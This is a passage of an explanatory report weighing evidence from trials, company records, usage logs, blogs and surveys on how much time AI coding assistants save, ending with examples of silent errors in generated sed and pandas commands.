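| Accenture | 320 | July 2023 | A random 61% could use it for about four months before the rest |
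| An electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Autumn 2023 | Everyone got access within about six weeks, in random order |

The final version of Cui and colleagues' paper, in *Management Science*, covers 4,867 developers. They estimate that those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3%. They counted each pull request as a task.

Many developers who had access to Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. Keen developers may be more likely to use Copilot and may get more done even without it, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who hadn't, and scaled up the difference to allow for low use. For example, if the first group finished 10% more tasks and only 40% used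 Copilot, the effect on each user would be 25%. This assumes that the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, which seems reasonable.

The scaling also magnifies chance differences, which were already large. Developers at Microsoft completed a pull request in only 37% of weeks, and those at Accenture in 13%. With so many zeros in the data, the estimate is imprecise even with thousands of developers. On the other measures, Copilot users saved 14% more changes to their code, which could easily be chance, and compiled it 38% more often. The increase in compiling may partly reflect trial and error, because people often run a suggestion as soon as they accept it to see whether it works.

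At Microsoft, Copilot significantly increased the output of recent hires and junior staff, but not of developers who had been there longer or held senior positions. This may have more to do with familiarity with the company's code than with skill, though it is sometimes taken to mean that assistants help weak programmers most. A recent hire may be an excellent programmer who doesn't yet know the code.

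### A slowdown in early 2025

Familiarity also mattered in METR's first trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a random draw decided whether they could use it. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, including any changes that reviewers asked for. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers could still choose not to use AI on these tasks, so the trial measured the effect of having it available.

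The 19% slowdown is an adjusted figure. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks done with AI were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
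| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Looking back, developers thought that an hour's work had taken about 48 minutes with AI, when it had taken about 71. They had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after using it for months.

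Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. That might explain why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

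Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers said AI did worse in them.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of it, and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning it up.
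- The AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a project did something in an unusual way.

This part of the analysis is tentative because 16 developers are too few to separate one cause from another. Inexperience with Cursor is a less likely explanation. More than half of the developers were new to it, but those who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

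Several of these causes hardly apply to routine scripting. A script that renames scanned letters, for example, doesn't have to fit into a million lines of existing code or follow many unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. But an administrator who already knows a command is in much the same position as these developers.

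### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. They completed more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

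METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than these estimates, mainly because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks and others refused to take part. One participant said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", meaning issues that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. AI would save 21.5% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks to a trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%, however carefully they randomize the tasks.

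METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandoned the tasks that were going slowly, the completed ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, and some told METR they had trouble saying how long each had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much.

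TFD (2026), who writes under those initials, used METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to test whether developers can tell where AI will help. The estimated time saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The estimate across all tasks was 6%, and the largest for any one developer was 25%.

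TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and developers by assuming that they made up half of the total and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the overall saving to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large saving, including the one-hour cut-off, and did not calculate how uncertain the figures are. The 20% is therefore more useful for showing how far missing tasks could distort the result than for estimating the true effect. Because AI can't save an hour on a ten-minute job, the one-hour cut-off also puts almost every short script in the 5% group.

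Researchers can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by setting the tasks themselves. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), registered in August 2026, is such a trial at a large IT services firm in India. It randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI, except that everyone in non-coding jobs got one of the two kinds of AI. Employees received some tasks as exact specifications and others as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague, which is closer to how requests arrive at work. The registry lists no results. Even when they appear, they may provide little evidence about simple scripts, because Bennett and colleagues removed every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given only the specification.

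### Command-line agents at Microsoft

Records of ordinary work also cover developers who would refuse to join a trial. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of two terminal-based coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, to its engineers. They estimate that engineers who adopted either tool merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

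It is hard to know how much the adopters would have merged without the tools. To estimate this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared active engineers who used one of the tools in the week of January 5, 2026, with active engineers who never used either. They divided the non-users at random into ten groups and fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier records, relating the adopters' daily output to that of the ten groups. They then used the model and the ten groups' output from January 5 to April 29 to predict the adopters' output without the tools. The 24% is the difference between that prediction and what the adopters actually merged.

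As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended the rollout had taken place on October 6, 2025, and correctly found almost no effect (an estimated 1.1% fewer pull requests). But these engineers, like the GitHub developers Quispe and Xu studied, chose whether to adopt, so a large new coding project could explain both the adoption and some of the extra pull requests.

Microsoft's engineers had had other AI tools for years, including code completion, chat and an agent inside their editors. So the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to those tools, and the total gain over working without AI could be larger. If hours and the size of pull requests stayed the same, a 24% gain would mean engineers spent about 19% less time on each pull request.

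The size of pull requests may well have changed, though. One engineer described making "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past". Others may have split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without increasing output. The increase seems to have outlasted any early enthusiasm. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain.

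Compared with their own weeks without either tool, engineers also merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. But people probably use a coding tool on more days when they have more coding to do, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result an association for a similar reason.

In the same kind of comparison, the increase was 25% for engineers who used only Copilot CLI and 11% for those who used only Claude Code. But Microsoft did not assign the tools at random, and some divisions got Claude Code first, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

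One senior engineer's account shows why output is hard to translate into time saved. A coding task often took 5 to 10 rounds of clarification and several more to fix errors, at 10 to 15 minutes per round. That adds up to hours, but the engineer spent most of that time in meetings or reviewing other people's work. Someone who needs one command before continuing with a job can't use the wait in the same way.

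### More code and slower reviews

Merging more pull requests doesn't necessarily mean finishing more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed work through later stages, using records from the analytics company Jellyfish. Their August version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted later or not at all. This comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton think that is plausible because the time firms take to approve new software often depends on legal and security checks.

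After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues, which are entries in a task-tracking system that a team closes once the work is in use. The number of resolved issues did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Larger issues could have hidden a real gain, but Chen and Stratton used a model to predict how long each issue would take and found no sign that issues had grown. Older assistants, such as completion and chat tools, had smaller effects on coding and no significant effect on resolved issues.

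Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, in which a colleague reads a change before accepting it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The paper's November update includes data up to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a commentary on the new version, software developer Woodruff (2026) reports larger effects at nearly every stage.

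| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | 13.7% more, borderline |
| Time until approval | Longer | 56.1% longer |

The newer figures weaken the claim that agents produce no extra software, since 13.7% more resolved issues would be a worthwhile gain. But finished work still grew less than half as much as the number of pull requests. According to Woodruff, a change now waits 60% longer for review, and the review takes 59% longer. Firms also seem to have moved effort from writing code to reading it, with an estimated 23% less labour on writing and 43% more on reading. Bug reports did not change significantly in number, which suggests that reviewers caught most of the additional faults.

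Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent halves the writing time but review takes 59% longer, the total falls from 5 hours to about 3.6, a saving of 28%. Without the slower review, the saving would be 40%. The author would see a saving of 50%, because the extra review work falls on a colleague. This is one reason developers and their managers can disagree in good faith about how much time an assistant saves.

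Developers who publish their code on GitHub show the same pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 of them and found that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article about the study, adds that developers released more apps in the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

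### Why a throwaway script may avoid the queue

The figures for finished software may understate how much assistants help with throwaway scripts, because most of the loss occurs during code review, which these scripts skip. Someone who asks for a script to rename their own files also checks it, runs it and uses the result. No colleague has to read it, so the person can use any time saved straight away.

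But review is slow partly because reviewers find faults. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers sent back more changes after firms adopted agents, and a script that only one person sees has no reviewer to do that. In the formula for time with AI, skipping review removes the colleague's share of c, the time spent checking, but may also reduce d, the chance of catching an error. Skipping review is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste little time.

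Scripts also tend to become permanent. If the script that totals sales by region is useful, somebody may schedule it to run every Monday, and colleagues may start to rely on its figures. It then needs the same review as other shared code, and reading and tidying it takes up part of the time saved at the start.

Even when none of the time saved is lost elsewhere, it may be only a small share of the week. An administrator who spends two hours a week on small scripts and does them in half the time gains one hour, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. A study that counts pull requests or resolved issues would not detect this gain, so a lack of evidence from such studies doesn't show that there is none.

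### What people hand over to an agent

Usage records from AI companies cover some of the small jobs that are never submitted as pull requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session as one kind of work.

| Main purpose of the session | Share of sessions |
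|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Writing new code | 25% |
| Operating software | 17% |
| Planning a change or understanding existing code | 14% |
| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% |
| Testing code or coordinating other agents | 5% |

Operating software includes configuring programs, running data pipelines and monitoring systems, so it is the category closest to an administrator's routine work. It grew from 14% of sessions in October to 21% in April. Data analysis and document writing together grew from about 10% to 20%, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. People are therefore handing over more of the work this report covers, although the shares don't show whether doing so saves them time.

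Anthropic also measured how often sessions succeeded. Under its strictest measure, a session counted as a success only if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change or the user's explicit approval. By this measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or higher expertise. These percentages are low partly because the evidence is often missing. For example, someone who asks for a count may be satisfied with the answer and close the window without saying so. When partial successes were included and no evidence was required, the success rates were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others.

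Expertise here means knowledge of the task, which need not include programming. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow, and notice when the script gets an unusual case wrong. People outside software jobs succeeded in 29% of sessions that produced code, by the strict measure, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. This fits the BCG trial, where consultants who couldn't code but knew what clean data looked like did most of a data-cleaning task with ChatGPT.

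The link between expertise and success is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. Claude rated both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user may therefore look less expert because the session went badly. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and similar value, which helps to rule out other explanations but not this one. It also didn't know what happened to the code afterwards.

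### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR has tried to estimate time saved from the same kind of record. A researcher there collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. The researcher divided these estimates by the time each person spent and got ratios from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

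A factor of 13 would mean that work which used to take a day and a half now takes about an hour. METR's researcher warns against reading it that way and calls the result a soft upper bound, with the true gain in productivity substantially lower. There are several reasons:

- **People do extra tasks because AI makes them cheap.** In a check of eight pull requests, staff would not have done three and a half of them without AI.
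- **They use AI where they expect it to help.** If someone does four hours of work at four times the usual speed and spends the other four hours in meetings, the day's overall gain is 2.5 times.
- **They specialise.** Someone who does the same kind of task every week would finish it faster by hand than the typical engineer the model had in mind.
- **The model guesses high.** Its estimates were usually within two to three times those of the staff, but in most of the 34 cases that METR checked, they were longer. The model also tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining.

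Staff who estimated their own speed-up also gave figures lower than the calculated ones. The person with the highest speed-up factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Working on several tasks in parallel may really make people faster, and METR notes that its randomized trials could have missed this effect by having people complete tasks one at a time. But the extra tasks may be less valuable.

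The method is also too coarse for one-liners. It measures the user's time in ten-minute blocks and counts a whole block if the user typed anything during it. Suppose someone spends one minute getting a command that would have taken eight minutes to look up. If they do nothing else with the agent in that block, the method records ten minutes with AI and eight without, which is a loss instead of a large saving. If they get five such commands in that block, it records a fourfold gain. For very short jobs, the result depends as much on how people group their requests as on how much time the assistant saves.

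## What users report, and how far reports match measurements

One-line commands don't produce pull requests, and they are too short to measure with a method that counts time in ten-minute blocks. Blog posts and surveys do cover them, because people can describe any work they remember. But few of the writers timed themselves, and hardly any did the same job by hand for comparison.

### Commands and throwaway scripts

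Several programmers have written small tools that turn a description into a command. Simon Willison introduced one for jq, a program that extracts and rearranges JSON data, in *Run a prompt to generate and execute jq programs using llm-jq* (2024). Drew Breunig described a similar tool for ffmpeg, which converts audio and video, in *Building an easier to use ffmpeg with llm* (2025). According to Breunig, people used to find ffmpeg commands through Google and copy them, then switched to ChatGPT and Claude. Breunig's script fetches the command from a model and has an option, `-x`, for running it. Without that option, the user can read the command first. Such tools mainly save users the search, so they help most with programs that people use too rarely to remember.

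One forum user asked a similar tool to convert a video to another format and got needlessly complicated commands that failed because of missing libraries. The commands worked once the user deleted the unnecessary parts. Someone who knew less about ffmpeg might have spent longer fixing them than searching the web.

In Entropic Thoughts' *q What do I title this article?*, a former sceptic says early models took too much work to be useful. The writer then made a script called `q`, which sends a short question to a model from the command line and asks for an answer in as few words as possible. It became one of the writer's most used scripts, which they credit largely to the instruction to be brief.

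On the blog The Universe of Discourse (2025), the programmer Mark Dominus describes asking Claude for a small program that runs a command once for each line of its input, a simplified version of `xargs`. Dominus had already written such a program by hand, and estimated that getting it from Claude would have taken 2% to 10% as long. Claude's program was not what Dominus would have written, but it was good enough. This is better evidence than most, because Dominus did not have to imagine doing the job by hand. But it is still an estimate, and the program was easier to ask for because Dominus had already worked out what it should do.

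Willison (2025), in *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, gives an even larger figure. Claude took 15 seconds to write a Python function that downloads a database, stops if the file is too big and checks that the data is valid. Willison would have needed almost 15 minutes to look up the details and get the code working, which would imply that Claude was 60 times as fast. But the 15 seconds covers only w, the time spent waiting. The request was more than 100 words long, which might take two minutes to type, and Willison insists that users must test whatever a model writes. If testing took three minutes, the whole job took a little over five, or about a third of the time by hand.

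In a longer example from the same article, Willison used Claude Code to write two scripts, one to collect links from the change history of some web tools and one to build a page listing them. The work took just over 17 minutes, and the model was busy for about five and a half of them. Willison never read the first script's code, but saw from its output that it had cut off the web addresses. The second script put all of a tool's changes under one heading. Claude corrected both faults on request. Willison later found another fault in the links that looking at the output had missed.

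The last step was to publish the page automatically, which Willison did not know how to set up. Claude's configuration worked, but Willison noticed that two publishing jobs were running at once, which a less curious user would have missed. Willison did not find the answer on a page of GitHub's documentation, but checked the project's settings on a hunch and found the option responsible.

In *How I Use "AI"* (2024), Nicholas Carlini describes a year of work with AI models. Carlini, a research scientist who mostly looks for ways to make such models fail, had used them to automate nearly every one-off script and monotonous task, and felt "at least 50% faster" at writing code. If that means 1.5 times the speed, the time saved is 33%. The figure is an overall impression, and the models are now more than two years old.

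### Converting files and cleaning data

*Using Claude Code to Build a WordPress to Jekyll Migration Tool* (2025) is a blogger's account of making a script to move posts from WordPress to Jekyll, a program that builds websites from text files. The blogger gave Claude a sample of the WordPress export file and described the format and file names that Jekyll needed. Claude produced a working draft of the Python script within minutes, and the blogger spent several more rounds refining it. Those minutes, like Willison's 15 seconds, cover only part of the job.

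*Scrappy Data Cleaning* describes using Claude Code on very messy data about 40 projects. For each project, the model had to extract facts such as the applicant and the amount of funding requested, and put them into a standard layout. The writer expected Claude Code to lose track of which folders it had processed if it did them all in one session, so they used a Bash script to start a new session for each folder. This is sensible because a model might skip a folder if it had to keep track of them itself. Someone still has to check for mistakes within each folder, such as a funding figure copied from the wrong line.

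In *Dr. Claude*, the developer of Harlequin, a program for querying databases, reports a bigger saving on analysis. The task was to estimate how many customers eventually convert, allowing for the delay before they do. Claude wrote all the Python and SQL and finished in a tenth of the time the developer would have needed six months earlier. The developer watched it run and was satisfied with the result, but called its way of querying the database "total lunacy" because it wrote a new 20-line script for every check. An expert who knows what the answer should look like can ignore this, but anyone else would find the series of throwaway scripts hard to follow.

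### Three kinds of benefit

People who say an assistant saves them time may mean that they finish a task faster, do a task they would otherwise have skipped, or do the same work with less effort. The table gives invented figures for one small chore.

| Benefit | Minutes spent without AI | Minutes spent with AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task, done faster | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| A task that would have been skipped | 0 | 10 | −10 |
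| The same task, with less effort | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Only the first row shows time saved. In the second, the person may well report saving 20 minutes, because the chore took ten minutes and would have taken 30 by hand. But without the assistant they would not have done it at all, so they have ten minutes less for other work. Whether that was a good use of ten minutes depends on how valuable the result is.

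Some of the most appealing accounts seem to be of this second kind. In *Odd Jobs for Claude*, the writer had found a student's handwritten lecture notes from 1852 in a barn. Claude transcribed 264 pages from 137 phone photos of the faded Swedish handwriting, and for most sessions the writer only had to ask for another ten pages. Transcribing the notes by hand would have taken weeks, so few people would have tried. Another job in the same post turned up nothing. The writer valued the honest answer as much as a success, but the time spent asking still counts against any time saved.

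A fair estimate of time saved compares using the assistant with what the person would have done without it, which is sometimes an easier task. In 2026, Willison wanted a 15-second video of an animated web page for a presentation, and Claude Code wrote a script that opened the page in a browser, clicked on it at intervals and recorded the result. Writing that script by hand might take an hour, but somebody without an assistant would probably have recorded the screen while clicking, which takes a few minutes, or used a still picture.

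Less effort is also a benefit, and may be why some developers in METR's first trial kept using AI although it slowed them down. Someone who dreads regular expressions may prefer five minutes with an assistant to five minutes of writing one. A person who ends the day less tired might also get more done, but that gain would appear in the extra work they finish, not in the time the chore takes.

### METR's survey of technical workers

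In a survey that ran from February to April 2026, METR tried to separate speed from value. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. They had an average of 12 years of programming experience, and half regularly used Claude Code. The questions covered their work as a whole, not just scripting.

The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR expected speed to rise more than value because people take on extra tasks that take little time with AI. In its example, a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's work would have taken 156 hours by hand, so the researcher worked 3.9 times as fast. But the work in the other 36 hours went no faster, and the website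 may hardly matter.

METR asked about value in three ways, partly to check whether people's answers were consistent. For example, someone who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that AI accounts for about half of its value. Answers to these two questions differed noticeably, although answers to the value questions tended to be correlated. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the answers were accurate, since people can be consistently wrong.

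METR also gives more direct reasons to doubt the size of the gains:

- Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier trial, in which developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, though their work may also differ from other people's.
- Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others, and thought a fifth had confused quantity with value.
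- Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who did may have had unusually strong views or unusual habits.

Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. They put the figure at 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they had at about the same time, but those developers were slower with AI. People who gained no time can therefore report a figure of this size, though the survey figure may still be right, since the trial involved different people doing different work.

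### Trust, and answers that are almost right

Much larger surveys cover whether developers trust what AI produces. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey received 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 included an answer to the question on trust. Those answers were as follows (Stack Overflow, 2026).

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
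| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up four of these answers and reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, compared with 31% a year earlier. Most of that jump probably comes from the wording. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. A developer who believed AI was often wrong could only say so then, but can now choose "when I can easily verify" without having changed their mind. The 2025 figure also varies between summaries. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust at 29%, down from 40%.

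The most common complaint in 2025, selected by 66% of respondents, was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Both figures are percentages of respondents, not of answers. A developer who gets one almost-right answer a month and a developer who gets ten a day would both select the first complaint, so the 66% can't be used to estimate p, the chance of an error.

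The condition that nearly half of respondents put on their trust is close to a rule that Willison (2025) quoted in May, that AI is worth using despite its errors if checking the output is faster than doing the work. In the formula for time with AI, the rule compares c, the checking time, with the time by hand. It leaves out the time spent asking, waiting and making repairs, which matters for a command that takes a minute to type, and it assumes that checking catches the errors.

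How developers use AI fits this caution. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Many respondents never do that work, so the low figure doesn't show that administrators avoid AI. But there are good reasons to hold back on a live system, where a mistake can do serious damage and a trial run may be impossible.

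### Hours saved per week

Surveys that ask for hours saved give unstable results. In 2025 Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. Of the developers, 99% said AI saved them time, and 68% said it saved more than ten hours a week. A year earlier, most developers had reported no real gain. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share saving ten hours or more fell to 26% in the 2026 survey.

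AI models improved a great deal between those two surveys, so a collapse in the true saving would be surprising. Part of the fall could be real if people now spend more time correcting larger amounts of AI output. InfoQ adds that engineering leaders report spending more time on this than developers do. But someone who has used an assistant every day for two years may also think of the assisted speed as normal and no longer remember how long the work took before. The people surveyed may have changed as well. Because the fall has so many possible causes, neither 68% nor 26% is a sound basis for estimating what an assistant saves.

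### Perceived and objective results in 45 studies

Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and counted how often those based on opinions and those based on measurements found a benefit. They classified the direction of 167 results from the 27 studies that explicitly examined productivity.

| Direction of result | Perceived (90 results) | Objective (77 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 71.1% | 54.5% |
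| Neutral | 16.7% | 29.9% |
| Negative | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Mixed | 5.6% | 1.3% |

Wittig and colleagues counted the directions of the effects because they could not combine their sizes. Averaging results across studies, as a meta-analysis does, requires a common scale. The 187 measures in these studies have none, and a typical study used only about five of them. Even for time on a task, studies reported seconds, hours, percentage changes, ratings or interview remarks, and the tasks ranged from short exercises to real work. A rating of "agree" on a five-point scale cannot be converted into minutes. Some studies reported only a general tendency, with no number.

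Counting only the direction of each result makes the studies comparable, but it holds surveys and timed studies to different standards. Suppose 45% of the people in a survey say they are faster, 35% notice no difference and 20% say they are slower. The review counts this as a positive result because "faster" is the most common answer. A timed study that finds a 10% reduction in time counts as neutral if chance can't be ruled out. So some of the gap between 71.1% and 54.5% could arise even if people in both kinds of study had gained the same amount. Wittig and colleagues also treat their statistical test of the gap as exploratory, because several results often came from the same paper.

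The wording of questions can also push perceived results upwards. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become less productive, and you can't tell which from the answer. Wittig and colleagues found that results about productivity were mostly positive, while five of the eight results about the AI tools themselves were negative, mainly because of wrong answers. Both findings can be true, because a tool that is often wrong can still save time if its mistakes are quick to find and fix.

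### Why reports and measurements differ

Checking is easy to forget because it doesn't feel like part of using the assistant. The answer arrives at a definite moment, as Claude's function did after 15 seconds, but reading and testing it blend into the rest of the job. A fault that turns up after the job seems finished, as one in Willison's links did, may take time from a different task on a different day, and few people would subtract that time from the original saving. Sometimes a colleague spends that time, and the person who used the assistant never hears about it.

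People also have to guess how long the work would have taken by hand. They may imagine writing a script from scratch when they would have copied an old one, searched the web or edited six files themselves. As people learn what AI does quickly, their mix of tasks changes. When a survey asks about speed, every extra job that takes little effort then counts as a large saving.

Bloggers choose what to write about, which makes their accounts even less typical than survey answers. They write about a command that took three seconds and worked, or one that deleted a folder or a database, but rarely about a request that saved forty seconds. The successes collected here therefore show what skilled programmers can achieve, not what a typical user gains. Several of these programmers built their own tools for the purpose.

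Exaggeration is not the only possible explanation for the difference, though. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were much better. It knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that collected both self-reports and measurements of the same outcome from the same people. In other comparisons, people with newer tools may be reporting gains that older experiments could not have found. Measurements also miss some of the work people do with AI, since developers in METR's later trial held back the tasks on which they most wanted AI, and company records leave out private scripts.

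### What self-reports are good for

Users' reports are more reliable about what people did than about how long the work would have taken without AI. The accounts of jq and ffmpeg establish that people use assistants for these programs, and the repairs they describe show what kinds of fault to expect. Surveys can also show which tasks people avoid giving to AI, whether they read the code or only look at its output, and why they trusted an answer, which timing data can't show.

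A report of time saved is most believable when the person has done the same job many times by hand. An administrator who spent 40 minutes a month on the same log report for three years knows the baseline well, and can compare it with the time the job takes now, including checks and corrections. For a one-off script, it is more useful to ask users what they would have done without the assistant than how much time they saved. If they would have done nothing, the script saved no time, though it may still have been worth having.

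METR recommends also asking managers or productivity researchers, because they may judge the value of the work more impartially than the people who did it. It also wants to survey the same respondents again, to compare the gain they expected by March 2027 with the gain they then report. Checking whether the reported gain is accurate would still require measuring it.

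## Wrong commands and scripts that look right

How much time an error wastes depends largely on how the code fails. Some faulty code stops at once with an error message, some runs normally but gives a wrong result (a silent error), and some does damage, such as deleting files, whether or not it prints anything. In studies of generated database queries and data analysis, most of the faulty code ran normally, so users can't rely on error messages.

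### Why an error message is cheap

When code fails at once, the user usually loses little more than r, the time to repair it. The user is still working on the job, remembers the request and can paste the error message into the assistant. With the invented values used earlier, r is four minutes. With the same values, a silent error takes up nearly 39 minutes on average, because the user misses three in ten and loses two hours to each of those. If half of the silent errors produced a message instead, the expected time per command would fall from about 7.5 minutes to 4.9, even though the assistant would be no more accurate.

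The command `sed -i`, which edits a file in place, usually fails in this cheap way on the wrong system. Suppose a Mac user asks how to change 2024 to 2025 throughout a file, and the assistant gives the Linux version:

```
sed -i 's/2024/2025/g' notes.txt
```

The command `sed -i 's/2024/2025/g' notes.txt` replaces 2024 with 2025 on Linux but fails on macOS. The macOS version of `sed` requires a file-name ending for a backup copy after `-i`, so it reads the replacement instruction as that ending and the file name as an instruction. It then stops with an error and leaves the file unchanged. Adding `-e`, as in `sed -i -e 's/2024/2025/g' notes.txt`, makes the right replacement on both systems, but macOS reads `-e` as the ending and leaves behind a backup called `notes.txt-e`. Running the command on a copy in an empty folder and then listing the folder reveals the extra file.

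In *QuoteBench*, a test of single Bash commands, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took commands that models had written in macOS sessions and ran them on both macOS and Linux. Success rates on the two systems differed by up to 8.9 percentage points, and some models' commands succeeded more often on Linux than on macOS. Naming the operating system when asking a chat assistant for a command is therefore worthwhile.

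Errors cause more trouble when they stop a script halfway through a job. A script that stops after renaming 200 of 400 letters leaves a mix of old and new names in the folder, and running it again may rename some letters twice.

### Silent errors in small commands

The join of orders and customers is a simple case. Suppose one customer has placed three orders, for 20, 30 and 50, and the customer table lists that customer twice, perhaps with an old and a new address. A user asks for total sales with the customer details attached, and the assistant writes this in pandas:

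```
orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")["amount"].sum()
```

Each order matches both customer rows, so the code prints 200 instead of 100, and nothing about the number looks wrong. Comparing either the total or the row count before and after the join reveals the error. Adding `validate="many_to_one"` to the merge also catches it, because pandas then stops with an error if a customer appears twice in the second table.

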